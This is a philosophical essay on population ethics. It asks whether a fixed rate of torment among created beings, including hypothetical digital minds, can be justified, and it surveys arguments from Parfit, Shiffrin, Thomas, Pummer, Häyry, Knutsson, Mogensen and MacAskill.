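Creation also makes it harder to say what a careless creator has done wrong. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Derek Parfit uses two nuclear accidents to explain why. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands. The same people would have existed if he had checked the tank, and they would have escaped the accident, so his laziness was worse for them.

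In the other, a community adopts a risky energy policy. Its standard of living is slightly higher for two centuries, and then a similar accident happens. But the policy has affected who marries whom and when they conceive their children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Parfit mentions that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries of such effects, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. The accident's victims had lives worth living and would otherwise never have lived, so the risky policy was not worse for them or for anyone else.

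This is the non-identity problem. Parfit thought the risky policy was still open to objection, and was inclined to think the objection as strong as the one against the technician. He tested this with two medical programmes, only one of which the state can afford. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that gives their children a disability. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving. With either programme, a thousand more children a year would be born without the disability. The first would prevent the disability in particular children, while the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

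The non-identity problem weakens only some of the complaints that members of a created population could make. A woman who endures a year of agony and then has sixty good years cannot say that her creator made her worse off, if the alternative was no life. A being in lifelong torment can object that its life is bad for it, without comparing that life to nonexistence. A suffering rate that counts both of them therefore combines a complaint that the non-identity problem weakens with a worse one against which it gives the creator no defence.

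In the posthumous paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit applied the same reasoning to happy lives. He argued that a happy life can be good for the person who has it, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Many people think this lack of a worse alternative means that existence cannot benefit anyone. Parfit replied that most good things are good in themselves. Friendship, for example, is good for us because of what it is like, not just because loneliness is worse. He thought it inconsistent to accept that a life of suffering is bad for someone in this way but deny that a happy life can be good for someone.

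If Parfit is right, supporters of growth can claim that 999,999 out of every million beings receive a real benefit, but not that those beings need it as travellers need roads. Parfit allowed that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but he thought this was a difference of degree. His view therefore lets us weigh happy lives against tormented ones again, but it does not settle how much weight each should get.

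He also explained why it matters whether the creator has a better option. Any child Sarah has will live well but die of a disease at forty. Clare would have such a child if she conceived now, but could have a child who lives to eighty if she waited two months. Most of us think that it is permissible for Sarah to have a child but that Clare should wait, although both would treat their actual child in the same way. A company with a safer design available is in Clare's position, so it cannot defend the riskier design by pointing out that the beings made from it would otherwise never have lived.

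### Bad luck and bad design

Suppose a company creates a million beings, and exactly one of them lives in torment. This could happen in two ways.

One mind in a created population of a million could suffer through bad luck. Every mind is sound when it starts, but soon afterwards a power surge damages one at random, and it suffers for the rest of its life. Before the surge, every mind, including that one, had a 999,999 in a million chance of escaping damage.

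Or the suffering could be built in. Suppose the company makes each mind from a different random combination of settings, and one combination produces a mind that can feel only agony. That mind never had a chance of a good life, because other settings would have produced a different mind, just as parents who wait a month to conceive have a different child.

| | Power surge | Bad settings |
|---|---|---|
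| Beings in torment | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| What the company knows in advance | One being will suffer, but not which | One being will suffer, but not which |
| The victim's own chance of a good life | 999,999 in a million | None |

The ex ante justification works for the victim of the surge. A guardian who cared only about that being could have accepted the risk on its behalf, as Ann's guardian accepted the second vaccine. The company can tell the victim that the victim had excellent prospects and was very unlucky.

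The company cannot honestly tell a mind with bad settings that creating it was a reasonable risk to take on its behalf. A guardian who cared only about that mind would have asked the company not to create it. The company can say only that minds made this way usually do well, which is a fact about the other minds. The suffering rate does not show this difference, because it is one in a million whether every mind shares the risk or one mind has settings that lead it to suffer.

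Some victims of existing risks had a chance of escaping harm, and others did not. Someone who dies in a car crash usually had a good chance of arriving safely. A child with Tay–Sachs disease had it from conception, so although the parents had a 75% chance of a healthy child, this child did not have a 75% chance of health. The possibility of repair complicates this distinction, since a doctor who corrected the faulty gene in an embryo would presumably be treating the same child. Similarly, a mind with one bad line of code could survive a correction, so it might have had a good life if someone had found the fault, but a mind that had to be completely rebuilt could not survive the change.

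### Whether the difference matters

Teruji Thomas of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives reasons to doubt the distinction in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019). He proposes principles for when we should treat two choices alike. In a talk on the paper he presents three of them, and applying them one after another connects a population with a built-in victim to a single being at risk:

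1. A million beings will exist, and one of them will be in torment because of its make-up.
2. A million beings will exist, and a lottery will decide which one is in torment. There is one victim whatever the result, so Thomas's principle about outcomes treats this like the first case.
3. A million beings will exist, with a one-in-a-million chance that all of them are in torment together. Each being has the same prospects as in the lottery, so his principle about persons treats the two alike.
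4. One being will exist, with a one-in-a-million chance of torment. His principle about scale treats a million beings with identical interests like one.

Anyone who accepts all three principles and thinks we may create the single being must also accept creating the population with the built-in victim. This argument is the most exact version of the step from "each person may run this risk" to "this share of people may be victims".

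However, someone who thinks a being is owed a chance of a good life will reject the move between the first two cases. Someone who shares the Dutch regulators' aversion to large disasters will reject the move from the lottery to the shared risk, because it treats one certain victim the same as a tiny chance of a million victims. Thomas says he is setting aside concerns about equality, which might count against treating such cases alike.

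He also argues that the distinction may depend on how we name people. Suppose the company names its minds Ann, Bea and so on, in the order it will start them, without knowing which one has the bad settings. For all the company knows, Ann has a 999,999 in a million chance of a good life, exactly as if she faced the surge. This is a good objection to relying on the company's ignorance. But "Ann" here just means "whichever mind starts first", and it would be strange to justify a mind's agony by saying that its place in the starting order had good odds.

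The surge might not be truly random either, because the wiring may already determine which mind it will hit. In that case, the victim's good odds also reflect ignorance. The two cases would still differ, because the company could have saved this victim by changing the wiring, but could have prevented the other victim's suffering only by creating someone else or nobody.

### Consent and gold from the sky

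Workers and travellers have some say in the risks they run, but nobody can ask a being before it is created whether it wants to exist. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that this lack of consent matters even when the life is good overall.

Shiffrin imagined a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortable, and he has no way of contacting them. He flies over the island and drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may well be glad of the money on balance. Shiffrin thought the rich man had still wronged him, because he had no right to risk seriously injuring people just to make them richer without asking them.

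A rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a burning car does nothing wrong. Parfit gives a similar example, in which a surgeon saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on his face, and he thought the surgeon deserved no blame. On Shiffrin's view, we may harm someone without consent to save him from a greater harm, but not to give him a "pure benefit", one that does not relieve anything bad. Creating someone gives him a pure benefit at most, since nobody is badly off before he exists.

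Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, finds this idea very plausible and gives a traffic example. A driver may go a little faster than is safe to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, but may not endanger pedestrians in the same way merely to make someone's pleasure more intense.

The tormented beings are much worse off than Shiffrin's islander, who at least kept the gold. But her argument also applies to the happy ones, because every life includes some serious harm, such as illness, grief and death. Matti Häyry writes in *The Unthinkable Conclusion* (2024) that Shiffrin used the argument mainly to claim that children should sometimes win wrongful-life cases even when their lives are worth living. He adds that it could support antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, but that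 she has consistently avoided this conclusion.

Defenders of procreation can reply that the islander had a comfortable life that he was entitled to keep as it was, and the rich man could have left him alone. A being who does not yet exist has no life to interfere with, so the usual reason for asking permission may not apply. This reply is more convincing for a being who turns out to be glad to exist than for one in torment, who would surely have refused if it could.

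Parfit's example of Sarah is also awkward for Shiffrin, because if Sarah may knowingly have a child who will die at forty, it seems permissible to impose a serious disadvantage on someone to give them a good life. Parfit used the example to criticise theories on which Clare's choice is wrong because it harms her child. Sarah's child suffers the same harm, yet most of us do not think Sarah acts wrongly. Parfit accepted that the harm could make Sarah's choice wrong if it were doubtful that the child's life would be worth living, so his criticism does not help to justify creating torment.

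### Exit and compensation

A miner who dislikes the risks of his job can resign, though with some hardship, and a nervous traveller can stay at home, but a created being can usually escape its life only by dying. A company could give each digital mind a way to switch itself off, which might cut a lifetime of torment to an hour. There is little reason to leave this out if it works. But a mind in agony may be too confused to use it, and a company could design minds that never wanted to. Leaving the switch unused would not amount to consent either, just as a man who finds himself on a dangerous ship does not agree to the voyage by declining to jump overboard.

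Compensation is possible only if the victim can still receive something good. An injured worker can use money to improve the rest of his life. Parfit asked whether existence itself could compensate the people harmed by the risky policy in his example, and he called this a difficult question. The question is easier for a being whose whole life is torment, because its existence contains nothing good to set against the suffering and it does not benefit from the happiness of the other 999,999.

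If engineers could find and repair a tormented mind, they might be able to compensate it fully. A mind that suffered for a year and then lived happily for a thousand could reasonably judge that its life was worth living. A creator who promised such repairs and could deliver them would have a stronger case than one who relied only on a low probability of suffering, though victims whom nobody detected would still go uncompensated.

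### The procreation asymmetry

All these replies depend on the claim that a good life counts in favour of creating the being who will live it, which many people deny. In his dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), Frick defends a strong form of the procreation asymmetry. He argues that we have strong reason not to create someone whose life would predictably be worse than nothing, but that the prospect of a good life gives us no moral reason to create someone. Frick's vaccine example also supports judging risks by each person's prospects, so someone can judge risks in that way and still deny that good prospects are a reason to create anyone.

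The asymmetry fits the difference between Eve and Zeke, since only Zeke can have a complaint. Critics find it arbitrary. MacAskill, quoted in Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, asks why creating a flourishing life should not be good if creating a life of suffering is bad. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell starts from the claim that it is good in itself for people with "awesome lives" to come into existence. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* identifies this as a core premise of his case, but someone who already accepts the asymmetry will probably reject it.

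If good lives give no reason to create anyone, nothing seems to offset the bad ones. In the trillion-being case, the million tormented lives would count against creation, with no weight given to the happy lives. Even one tormented life would be enough to forbid creating a population of any size, however low the resulting rate of torment.

Thomas examines the rule that only harm counts when we decide whether to create someone. Suppose we can create Eve, whose life depends on a coin toss. She will have an excellent life, scoring 100, if the coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad one, scoring −1, if it lands on its edge. The rule forbids creating her, because doing so carries some expected harm and not doing so carries none. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule also forbids anyone to have children. Thomas considers this a reason to reject it.

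Thomas suggests judging an uncertain life by its expected score, which is the average of its possible scores weighted by probability. If a planned being's expected score is below zero, we ought not to create it. If it is above zero, we may create the being but need not. Thomas finds a parallel rule plausible for groups. If the average life in a new population would certainly be good, we may create the population, even if some of its members would have bad lives. He says a good life can "offset, but not outweigh" the harm of a bad one.

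This rule for groups sets the same limit on the share of tormented lives as adding up welfare does. A classical utilitarian thinks we ought to create a population below the limit if we have no better option, while Thomas thinks we may create it or not. On his view, a company that gives up its plan because of the million victims violates no duty to the happy beings, so supporters of growth need another reason to say it should go ahead.

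Thomas also asks why, if happy lives can justify the suffering of other created beings, they cannot also justify harming people who already exist. He imagines that creating Eve and Cain, who would each score 9, lowers Adam's score from 10 to 9. Some defenders of the asymmetry say that we must not do this to Adam, others say that we may, and Thomas leaves the question open. A supporter of growth who would forbid even a small harm to Adam, but permit a lifetime of torment for a created being, has to explain why the created victim deserves less protection.

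### Happiness that permits but does not require

Pummer uses two kinds of reason to explain how happiness can justify creation without making it a duty. A requiring reason counts towards making an act obligatory, while a permitting reason can only help to make an act permissible. Suppose you could save a stranger from a falling boulder by putting your legs in its path. The stranger's life gives you a strong requiring reason to do it, but the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, so you may either save the stranger or refuse.

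Pummer applies the distinction between requiring and permitting reasons to creation. The suffering in a future life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, and the happiness gives us a permitting reason to create it. Amy, for example, would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. We have no duty to create her, but her happiness is enough to make creating her permissible. Without the permitting reason, it would be wrong to have any child who would ever suffer. Pummer notes that other harm-based theories, including Shiffrin's, do not distinguish these two kinds of reason. He warns that a theory with only requiring reasons must either forbid procreation or treat happiness as a reason that can require it.

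Pummer treats risk in a similar way. In another version of the example, Amy has a 99% chance of sixty happy years and a 1% chance of six months of suffering with no happiness. Her expected happiness is 59.4 years and her expected suffering is less than two days. Pummer thinks we may create her, because the small risk gives only a weak reason against creating her and the large chance of happiness gives a strong permission to do so.

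Pummer is less confident when the suffering and the happiness belong to different people. Suppose one button creates both Albert, who has sixty happy years, and Zara, who has six months of suffering and nothing else. Pummer says many of us will find it wrong to press this button, even if we would create Amy. He thinks happiness gives a stronger permission when it occurs in the same life as the suffering. His view therefore allows a distinction between bad luck and bad design, which Thomas's principles remove.

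Still, Pummer rejects a complete ban on creating people when one of them will have a bad life. He thinks it would be permissible to create billions of very happy people along with one person whose life was slightly worse than nothing. He suspects the same is true if the one victim is Zeke, with his sixty years of suffering, though he admits this is more controversial. But he does not think that any number of barely happy people could justify creating Zeke.

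This gives only limited support to a rate of one in a million. One Zeke among billions is a rate below one in a billion, which is more than a thousand times lower. Pummer offers no formula for moving from one case to the other, and he thinks the interests of different people add up only partly. Two people who accept his theory could disagree about the trillion beings without either making a mistake in reasoning.

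His theory does give a firm answer when the creator has a better option. Suppose that instead of Amy we could create Bobby, who would have the same sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's happiness then does not permit us to choose her over Bobby, since he would be just as happy. Creating Amy is therefore wrong, though it would be permissible if we could not create Bobby. This works like the duty to reduce a risk that is already within the limit, and it applies even though the safer design would produce different beings. A company could not use a design with a one-in-a-million rate of torment if another design offered the same happiness with a lower rate at no extra cost.

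### Häyry's endless family lines

Häyry argues that even the most careful parents will eventually cause a terrible life. He imagines couples who do everything they can to give their children good lives, and succeed. Their children have children, and so on, until in the distant future each family line produces at least one person whose life is not worth living. The couples are a necessary part of the cause, and they could have foreseen it. Häyry adds the premise that we may not harm a few people to benefit many others, and concludes that nobody should have children.

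He presents this as an exploration of where Parfit's ideas could lead, not as a defence of antinatalism. The claim about family lines is his factual premise, and he does not calculate how likely it is. A simple example shows why it might be true. Suppose each new life has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being not worth living, each descendant has two children, and no two descendants have children together. After twenty generations, or about 500 years, a person would have had roughly 2.1 million descendants, and the chance that at least one had such a life would be about 88%.

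The premise is less secure if these assumptions change. Many family lines die out after a few generations, and a line with one child per generation would need nearly 700,000 generations to reach a 50% chance of including a victim. The risk could also fall over time. If it dropped to a quarter of its previous level in each generation while the number of descendants doubled, the expected number of victims would stay at about one in a million however long the line continued. Häyry considers a world without such lives unrealistic, but many lines could have no victims even if the risk never reached zero.

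Counting by family line also counts each victim many times. Someone born twenty generations from now could have up to about a million ancestors living today, and by Häyry's argument every one of them is responsible for the same bad life. In a population of stable size, one in a million people born in each generation is a victim. Contributing to that outcome may be wrong, but saying that every line contains a victim makes the harm sound more common than it is.

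The moral premise is more doubtful. Häyry first says that we should not "routinely" condone sacrificing a few people for the many, which most people would accept. But his formal argument needs the stronger claim that benefits to others can never justify harming anyone. That would rule out air travel, because falling parts will injure some people on the ground. He also assumes that only benefits to others could justify the harm. A defender of the ex ante view would appeal instead to the victim's own prospects, which were good if its misfortune was a matter of luck. This reply fails for victims whose suffering was built in, and distant generations would include both kinds of victim.

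### Knutsson on the loss of happiness

Knutsson reaches a more cautious conclusion by asking which features make it wrong to impose a risk. Imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is great, when the person at risk has not consented, and when someone else makes the decision or receives the benefit. Large projects to fill space with happy beings seem to have all these features, and the benefit would be a pure one. He concludes that people who want such a future should generally keep to measures that do not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, such as preventing wars and improving political institutions.

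Knutsson extends the problem of built-in victims to whole futures. A wonderful future and a terrible one would be so different that they would probably contain different people. Those who suffer in the terrible future would never have lived in the wonderful one, so they never had a good chance of happiness. Supporters of space settlement may say that the future has a good chance of being wonderful and only a small chance of being terrible, but those odds cannot justify these people's suffering ex ante.

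Knutsson also denies that the absence of happy lives is a risk or a disaster. In his view, a lifeless planet is not in a bad state and needs no help. Parfit, by contrast, imagined that everyone could live for a thousand years if they had no more children, and believed that choosing this would probably make things very much worse. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, although he says that his analysis does not depend on this doubt. Someone who believes in positive value can still accept his point about who bears the risk, but will see a loss in leaving happy lives uncreated and may accept some suffering to avoid that loss.

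Knutsson sets no acceptable level of suffering and says only that the moral problem grows with the amount we risk. The idea of a pure benefit is also hard to apply outside invented examples. He concedes that entertainment may not be a pure benefit if it relieves boredom. A population of new minds might also cure diseases or do dangerous work, in which case the tormented minds would suffer partly to relieve the problems of people who already exist. That would remove the objection that nobody needed these minds, but they would still be harmed for someone else's sake.

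## Whether a fixed rate stays tolerable as the population grows

Knutsson holds that the moral problem grows with the amount of suffering at risk. His view conflicts with any fixed rate, because doubling a population at a fixed rate doubles the number of victims. American regulators acted partly in line with his view when they tolerated a lower rate of cancer in larger groups than in smaller ones. Philosophers have tried to isolate the effect of size with thought experiments that keep the share of people who suffer the same and change only how many people there are, or when and where they live.

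### Parfit's Absurd Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared two futures with the same enormous number of people. In both, nearly everyone lives far better than most people on Earth do now, but one person in every ten billion has a life not worth living. In the first future, everyone lives in a single century, while in the second, they are spread over ten billion centuries. Parfit showed that a view he seems to have once found attractive implies that the first future is very bad and the second very good, which he called the Absurd Conclusion.

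As Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, explain, the conclusion follows from three claims:

1. Within any period, extra good lives add less and less value.
2. Good lives in a new period count in full again.
3. A bad life is equally bad however many other people there are.

Each claim has some appeal. Doubling the number of happy people in a century from ten to twenty billion may not seem to make the century twice as good, many people want humanity to last a long time, and the millionth person in agony suffers as much as the first.

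Suppose each future contains 10²⁰ people, so ten billion people in each have terrible lives. For simplicity, the first ten billion good lives in any century score +1 each, any further good lives in that century score 0, and every terrible life scores −100.

| | Good lives | Terrible lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one century | 10¹⁰ | −10¹² | about −10¹² |
| Spread over ten billion centuries | about 10²⁰ | −10¹² | about 10²⁰ |

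The suffering rate in both futures is one in ten billion, 10,000 times lower than one in a million. Anyone who accepts the three claims therefore cannot tell from the rate alone whether a population is good.

Parfit never said exactly what was absurd about this result. One possible reason is that when people live should matter no more than where they live, especially since space and time are similar in physics. Someone who accepts this could keep the first and third claims but drop the second, so that each additional good life adds less value as the total number across all times and places grows.

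### The same suffering on many planets

Beard and Kaczmarek find that this change leads to "Another Absurd Conclusion", in which a very good population could become worse, and eventually very bad, merely because more groups exactly like it came into existence. For example, it might be good that there is life on Earth, despite some suffering, but bad if many other planets also had life, even if nobody there lived any worse than people on Earth.

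With the scores above, a planet of ten billion people, one of whom has a terrible life, is worth almost 10¹⁰. Each additional planet like this adds nothing for its good lives and subtracts 100 for its terrible one. The total becomes negative beyond about a hundred million planets.

Supporters of growth can use this case to argue that size should not matter. If one such planet is good, and no planet affects any other, it is hard to see how a hundred million of them could be bad. Opponents can answer that a hundred million people would then have terrible lives, and that nobody needed the extra happiness on the other planets. Many people may feel some sympathy with this answer, since participants in the study by Caviola and colleagues became less keen on larger happy civilisations as the numbers grew.

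### The Simple View

Parfit's solution was to reject the first claim. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he defended the Simple View that anyone's existence is in itself good if that person's life is worth living. On this view, the goodness does not diminish as more such people exist, and it has no upper limit. He kept the third claim, writing that the badness of more suffering "would never decline", and said that we cannot plausibly treat good lives differently in this respect. But he also accepted some asymmetries between happiness and suffering, and he gave little argument that this difference could not be one of them.

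*What's really wrong with the Limited Quantity View* (2001) rejects Parfit's argument against one view that limits the value of quantity, but offers a different objection to that view and to many other utilitarian views. It therefore gives opponents of growth little help.

Supporters of a fixed rate need population size not to affect whether a rate is tolerable. This holds on the Simple View, where good and bad lives both keep their full value however many there are, as it does for anyone who simply adds up welfare. But the Simple View does not determine which rate is low enough. If a creator underestimates how bad torment is and chooses too high a rate, a population of a trillion will be a thousand times as bad as one of a billion.

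The Simple View also makes it harder to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. If small amounts of goodness keep adding up, enough of them should exceed any large amount. Parfit compared this to a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop of milk but together hold a great mass of it.

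He tried to avoid the conclusion by adding that it is better for enough people with excellent lives to exist than for any number of people with much less good lives to exist. He also noted that enough of some bad things could be worse than any amount of others. If that applies to suffering, it would threaten every fixed rate, because some lives might be so bad that no number of milder harms could equal them.

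### Three rules for how many people may suffer

Let *y* be the number of happy people and *x* the number who suffer severely. A fixed ratio allows one sufferer for every *c* happy people, so *x* can be at most *y*/*c*. A logarithmic allowance requires *x* to be below *a* + *b* ln *y*, where someone has to choose the constants *a* and *b*. A lexical threshold allows no lives below a certain depth of suffering, however large *y* is.

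The logarithmic rule comes from a short post on an internet forum, not from a developed theory. The post proposes it as a compromise between a fixed ratio, which permits astronomical amounts of suffering, and a threshold, which can rule out a world that is almost entirely happy. The post is about amounts of happiness and suffering, which the table below simplifies to numbers of people. The table uses one sufferer per million happy people for the fixed ratio, and *a* = 0 and *b* = 1,000 for the logarithmic rule.

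| Rule | Sufferers allowed with 10¹⁰ happy people | Sufferers allowed with 10²⁰ happy people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | 10,000 (1 in a million) | 10¹⁴ (1 in a million) |
| Logarithmic allowance | about 23,000 (about 2 in a million) | about 46,000 (about 5 in 10¹⁶) |
| Lexical threshold | 0 | 0 |

With these constants, the logarithmic rule is more lenient than the fixed ratio at ten billion people and stricter above about 24 billion. The fixed ratio allows one more sufferer for every million additional happy people, whatever the population. The logarithmic rule requires ten million additional happy people for each one when the population is ten billion, and 10¹⁷ when it is 10²⁰.

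The choice of constants matters a great deal in small populations. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1,000, the limit would allow about 6,900 people in torment alongside a thousand happy people, which hardly anyone would accept. Lowering *a* to −20,000 would forbid any sufferers until there were about 485 million happy people, then allow about 3,000 sufferers for 10¹⁰ happy people and 26,000 for 10²⁰. The post gives no method for choosing between such values.

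The logarithmic rule also has the problem that Beard and Kaczmarek describe. Two distant planets might each have ten billion happy people and 23,000 in torment, which is just within the limit. Together they have 46,000 sufferers, but the limit for twenty billion happy people is only about 23,700. The planets are therefore acceptable separately but not together, so a company could again escape the limit by dividing its work among subsidiaries.

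Other rules could also let the number of sufferers rise more slowly than the population. If the number allowed rose with the square root of *y*, and was again 23,000 at 10¹⁰, it would be 2.3 billion at 10²⁰, or about 1 in 43 billion. This is closer to how American agencies treated cancer risks. The number of expected victims they ignored rose slightly faster than the square root of the population, although that comparison uses only two population sizes.

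### Mogensen's argument for a lexical threshold

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical threshold from five premises. A "lousy" life in that paper is one that falls just short of being worth living.

1. For any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
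3. Adding the same group of people to two populations never changes which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lousy lives.
5. However many good lives we add to a population, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only lousy.

Mogensen bases the fourth premise on a case from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, in which ten billion people live long lives of unrelieved agony. Many people find it hard to believe that any number of merely lousy lives could be worse than that.

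The first step is to show that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose one tortured life was no worse than a million lousy ones. By the second and third premises, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million lousy ones, and so on, until ten billion tortured lives were no worse than 10¹⁶ lousy ones. This contradicts the fourth premise, if that premise is about ten billion tortured lives. The same reasoning works if we replace a million with any other number of lousy lives, and the first premise rules out that the two groups cannot be compared.

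However many blissful lives are added to a population, the fifth premise implies that adding some number of lousy lives with them would make the addition bad overall. One tortured life is worse than all of those lousy lives, so it would also make the addition bad. Therefore, no amount of happiness in other people can make up for a single tortured life.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, though some philosophers think Le Guin's story about Omelas, the happy city that depends on one child's misery, supports it. He suspects that we sympathise with the people who leave Omelas because the citizens wrong the child, not because no happiness could outweigh the child's suffering. He would no longer react the same way if the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness did not depend on the child's suffering, but helping the child would destroy that happiness.

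He thinks the biggest problem with the conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, because the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. A defender could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it, but the rule would then permit all torment less severe than that.

### Ways to resist the argument

Mogensen cannot take rejecting the second premise seriously, and he finds the third very compelling. Without the third, whether a new life makes the world better could depend on people whom nobody can affect. Parfit objected to such theories because a couple deciding whether to have children should not need to study ancient Egypt. The logarithmic rule conflicts with the third premise because, under that rule, the evaluation of each of the two planets depends on whether the other exists. Its defenders can therefore reject Mogensen's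 argument, but they must accept that distant populations can affect such evaluations.

He finds it more plausible to reject the first premise, because some populations may be too different to rank. However, the other premises still imply the weaker version of the threshold, which limits the number of tortured lives. Given Mulgan's case, Mogensen suggests that ten billion is a reasonable limit. He cites an estimate that 10²⁸ people are still to come, so ten billion would be only one in 10¹⁸ of them. In the example of 10²⁰ people above, exactly ten billion have terrible lives. If those lives were bad enough, this weaker threshold would make both of Parfit's futures worse than having no people at all, whether the people lived in one century or over ten billion centuries.

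Rejecting the fourth premise usually means accepting that a large enough number of lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Total utilitarians already accept this, and some philosophers do not find it repugnant. The premise is itself a lexical claim, so it faces the objection that lexical views give too much importance to tiny probabilities. Someone could instead reject the premise by saying that neither group is worse than the other. But Mogensen shows that this view, combined with the other premises except the first, implies that the end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however happy everyone else was.

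Critics of lexical views often ask where the threshold could lie. Pains form a continuous series from mild to agonising, and it seems strange that a pain just above some point could be worse than any number of pains just below it. Parfit replied to this kind of objection that very different goods or harms are only roughly comparable, so there could be a wide zone, rather than a sharp line, in which neither of two things is better than the other. This makes a threshold more believable, but a regulator enforcing one would still have to choose a point within the zone.

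Finally, someone could reject the fifth premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of lousy lives can outweigh them. Mogensen describes one such theory, lexical total utilitarianism. It gives each life two scores, one for deep matters, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for more trivial goods and harms. It adds up each score across all lives and compares the totals for deep matters first. The trivial totals count only if the deep totals are equal.

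On this theory, a fixed ratio can remain tolerable as the population grows. Suppose an excellent life scores +1 on deep matters, a tortured life scores −1,000, and a lousy life scores 0 on deep matters and −1 on trivial ones. A population of any size is then better than nothing if it has more than a thousand excellent lives for each tortured one, even if it also contains a trillion lousy lives. Supporters of growth can therefore accept Mogensen's fourth premise and still defend a tolerable rate of torture, but only if they are willing to disregard any number of mildly bad lives.

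That exchange could be large, because most animals may have lives of this kind, as Mogensen suggests. There are about 10,000 trillion ants. A cod can produce a million or more young, and nearly all of them die before they can breed. If such short lives are slightly worse than no life at all and the fifth premise is true, these lives could together outweigh all human happiness. Without the fifth premise, the best human lives could outweigh them no matter how many there were.

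### How heavily bad things count in the value of a future

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how hard it would be to reach a future at least half as good as the best one humanity could achieve. Humanity could miss that target by getting the trade-off between happiness and suffering wrong. Future leaders might allow some suffering to continue, perhaps out of respect for people's autonomy, when they should have weighed it extremely heavily.

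The effect of a small share of suffering on a population's total value depends on how good and bad things are added up. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, each happy planet adds a fixed amount and each miserable planet subtracts a fixed amount, however many others there are. A tiny share of bad lives then barely affects the total, unless those lives are far worse than the others are good.

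Linear views also have a problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a guaranteed utopia in our solar system, with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people alive at any time. On a linear view, this is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future spread across the universe, and extinction otherwise. Someone who defends a fixed rate by saying that good lives never lose value as their number grows must therefore either accept that gamble or explain why we should not want it.

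Many people would think that such a utopia was already at least half as good as any future could be. This suggests an upper limit on how good a future can be. There are two ways to apply one:

- **Separately:** add up the good things and limit their total value, do the same for the bad things, and then combine the results.
- **Jointly:** subtract the bad things from the good ones first, and then limit the value of what remains.

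Moorhouse and MacAskill show how demanding the separate method can be. They imagine a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, where one part in 10²², equivalent to a single star system, is bad instead of good. If one star's worth of good is more than half as good as possible, and bad things count equally, then one star's worth of bad is more than half as bad as possible. The whole future therefore has less than half of the possible value, although its rate of bad things is 10¹⁶ times lower than one in a million.

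The joint method is more lenient, because the good things on the other stars almost completely cancel out the bad part. But it has a strange result. If good and bad are exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, the future is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy civilisation around a single star would make it at least half as good as the best possible future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that there is any limit to how bad things can get, since a terrible world could always be larger. If good things have a limit but bad things don't, and we total the two separately, a fixed rate of suffering eventually becomes intolerable as the population grows. Suppose all the happiness in the universe could make up for at most a million tormented lives. At a suffering rate of one in a million, the population could grow to a trillion before it became worse than nothing, and at one in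 a billion, it could grow to a quadrillion. A lower rate allows a larger population, but the maximum number of victims is still a million.

Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them, but the result depends heavily on the method. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views, each with a one-third chance of being right. On all three, extinction has a value of 0 and the best achievable future has a value of 1. The worst future has a value of −1 on two of the views and −10,000 on the third. Its average value is about −3,300, and nearly all of that comes from one view that is probably wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this method arbitrary because it assumes that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views.

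In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty about morality. The estimate appears in a footnote and comes from draft work, so it is hard to assess. If a terrible life is as bad as a happy life is good before weighting, a weight of four would limit terrible lives to 20% of a population, and a weight of ten to about 9%. For a weight of ten to produce a limit of one in a million, a terrible life would have to be about 100,000 times as bad as a happy life is good before weighting.
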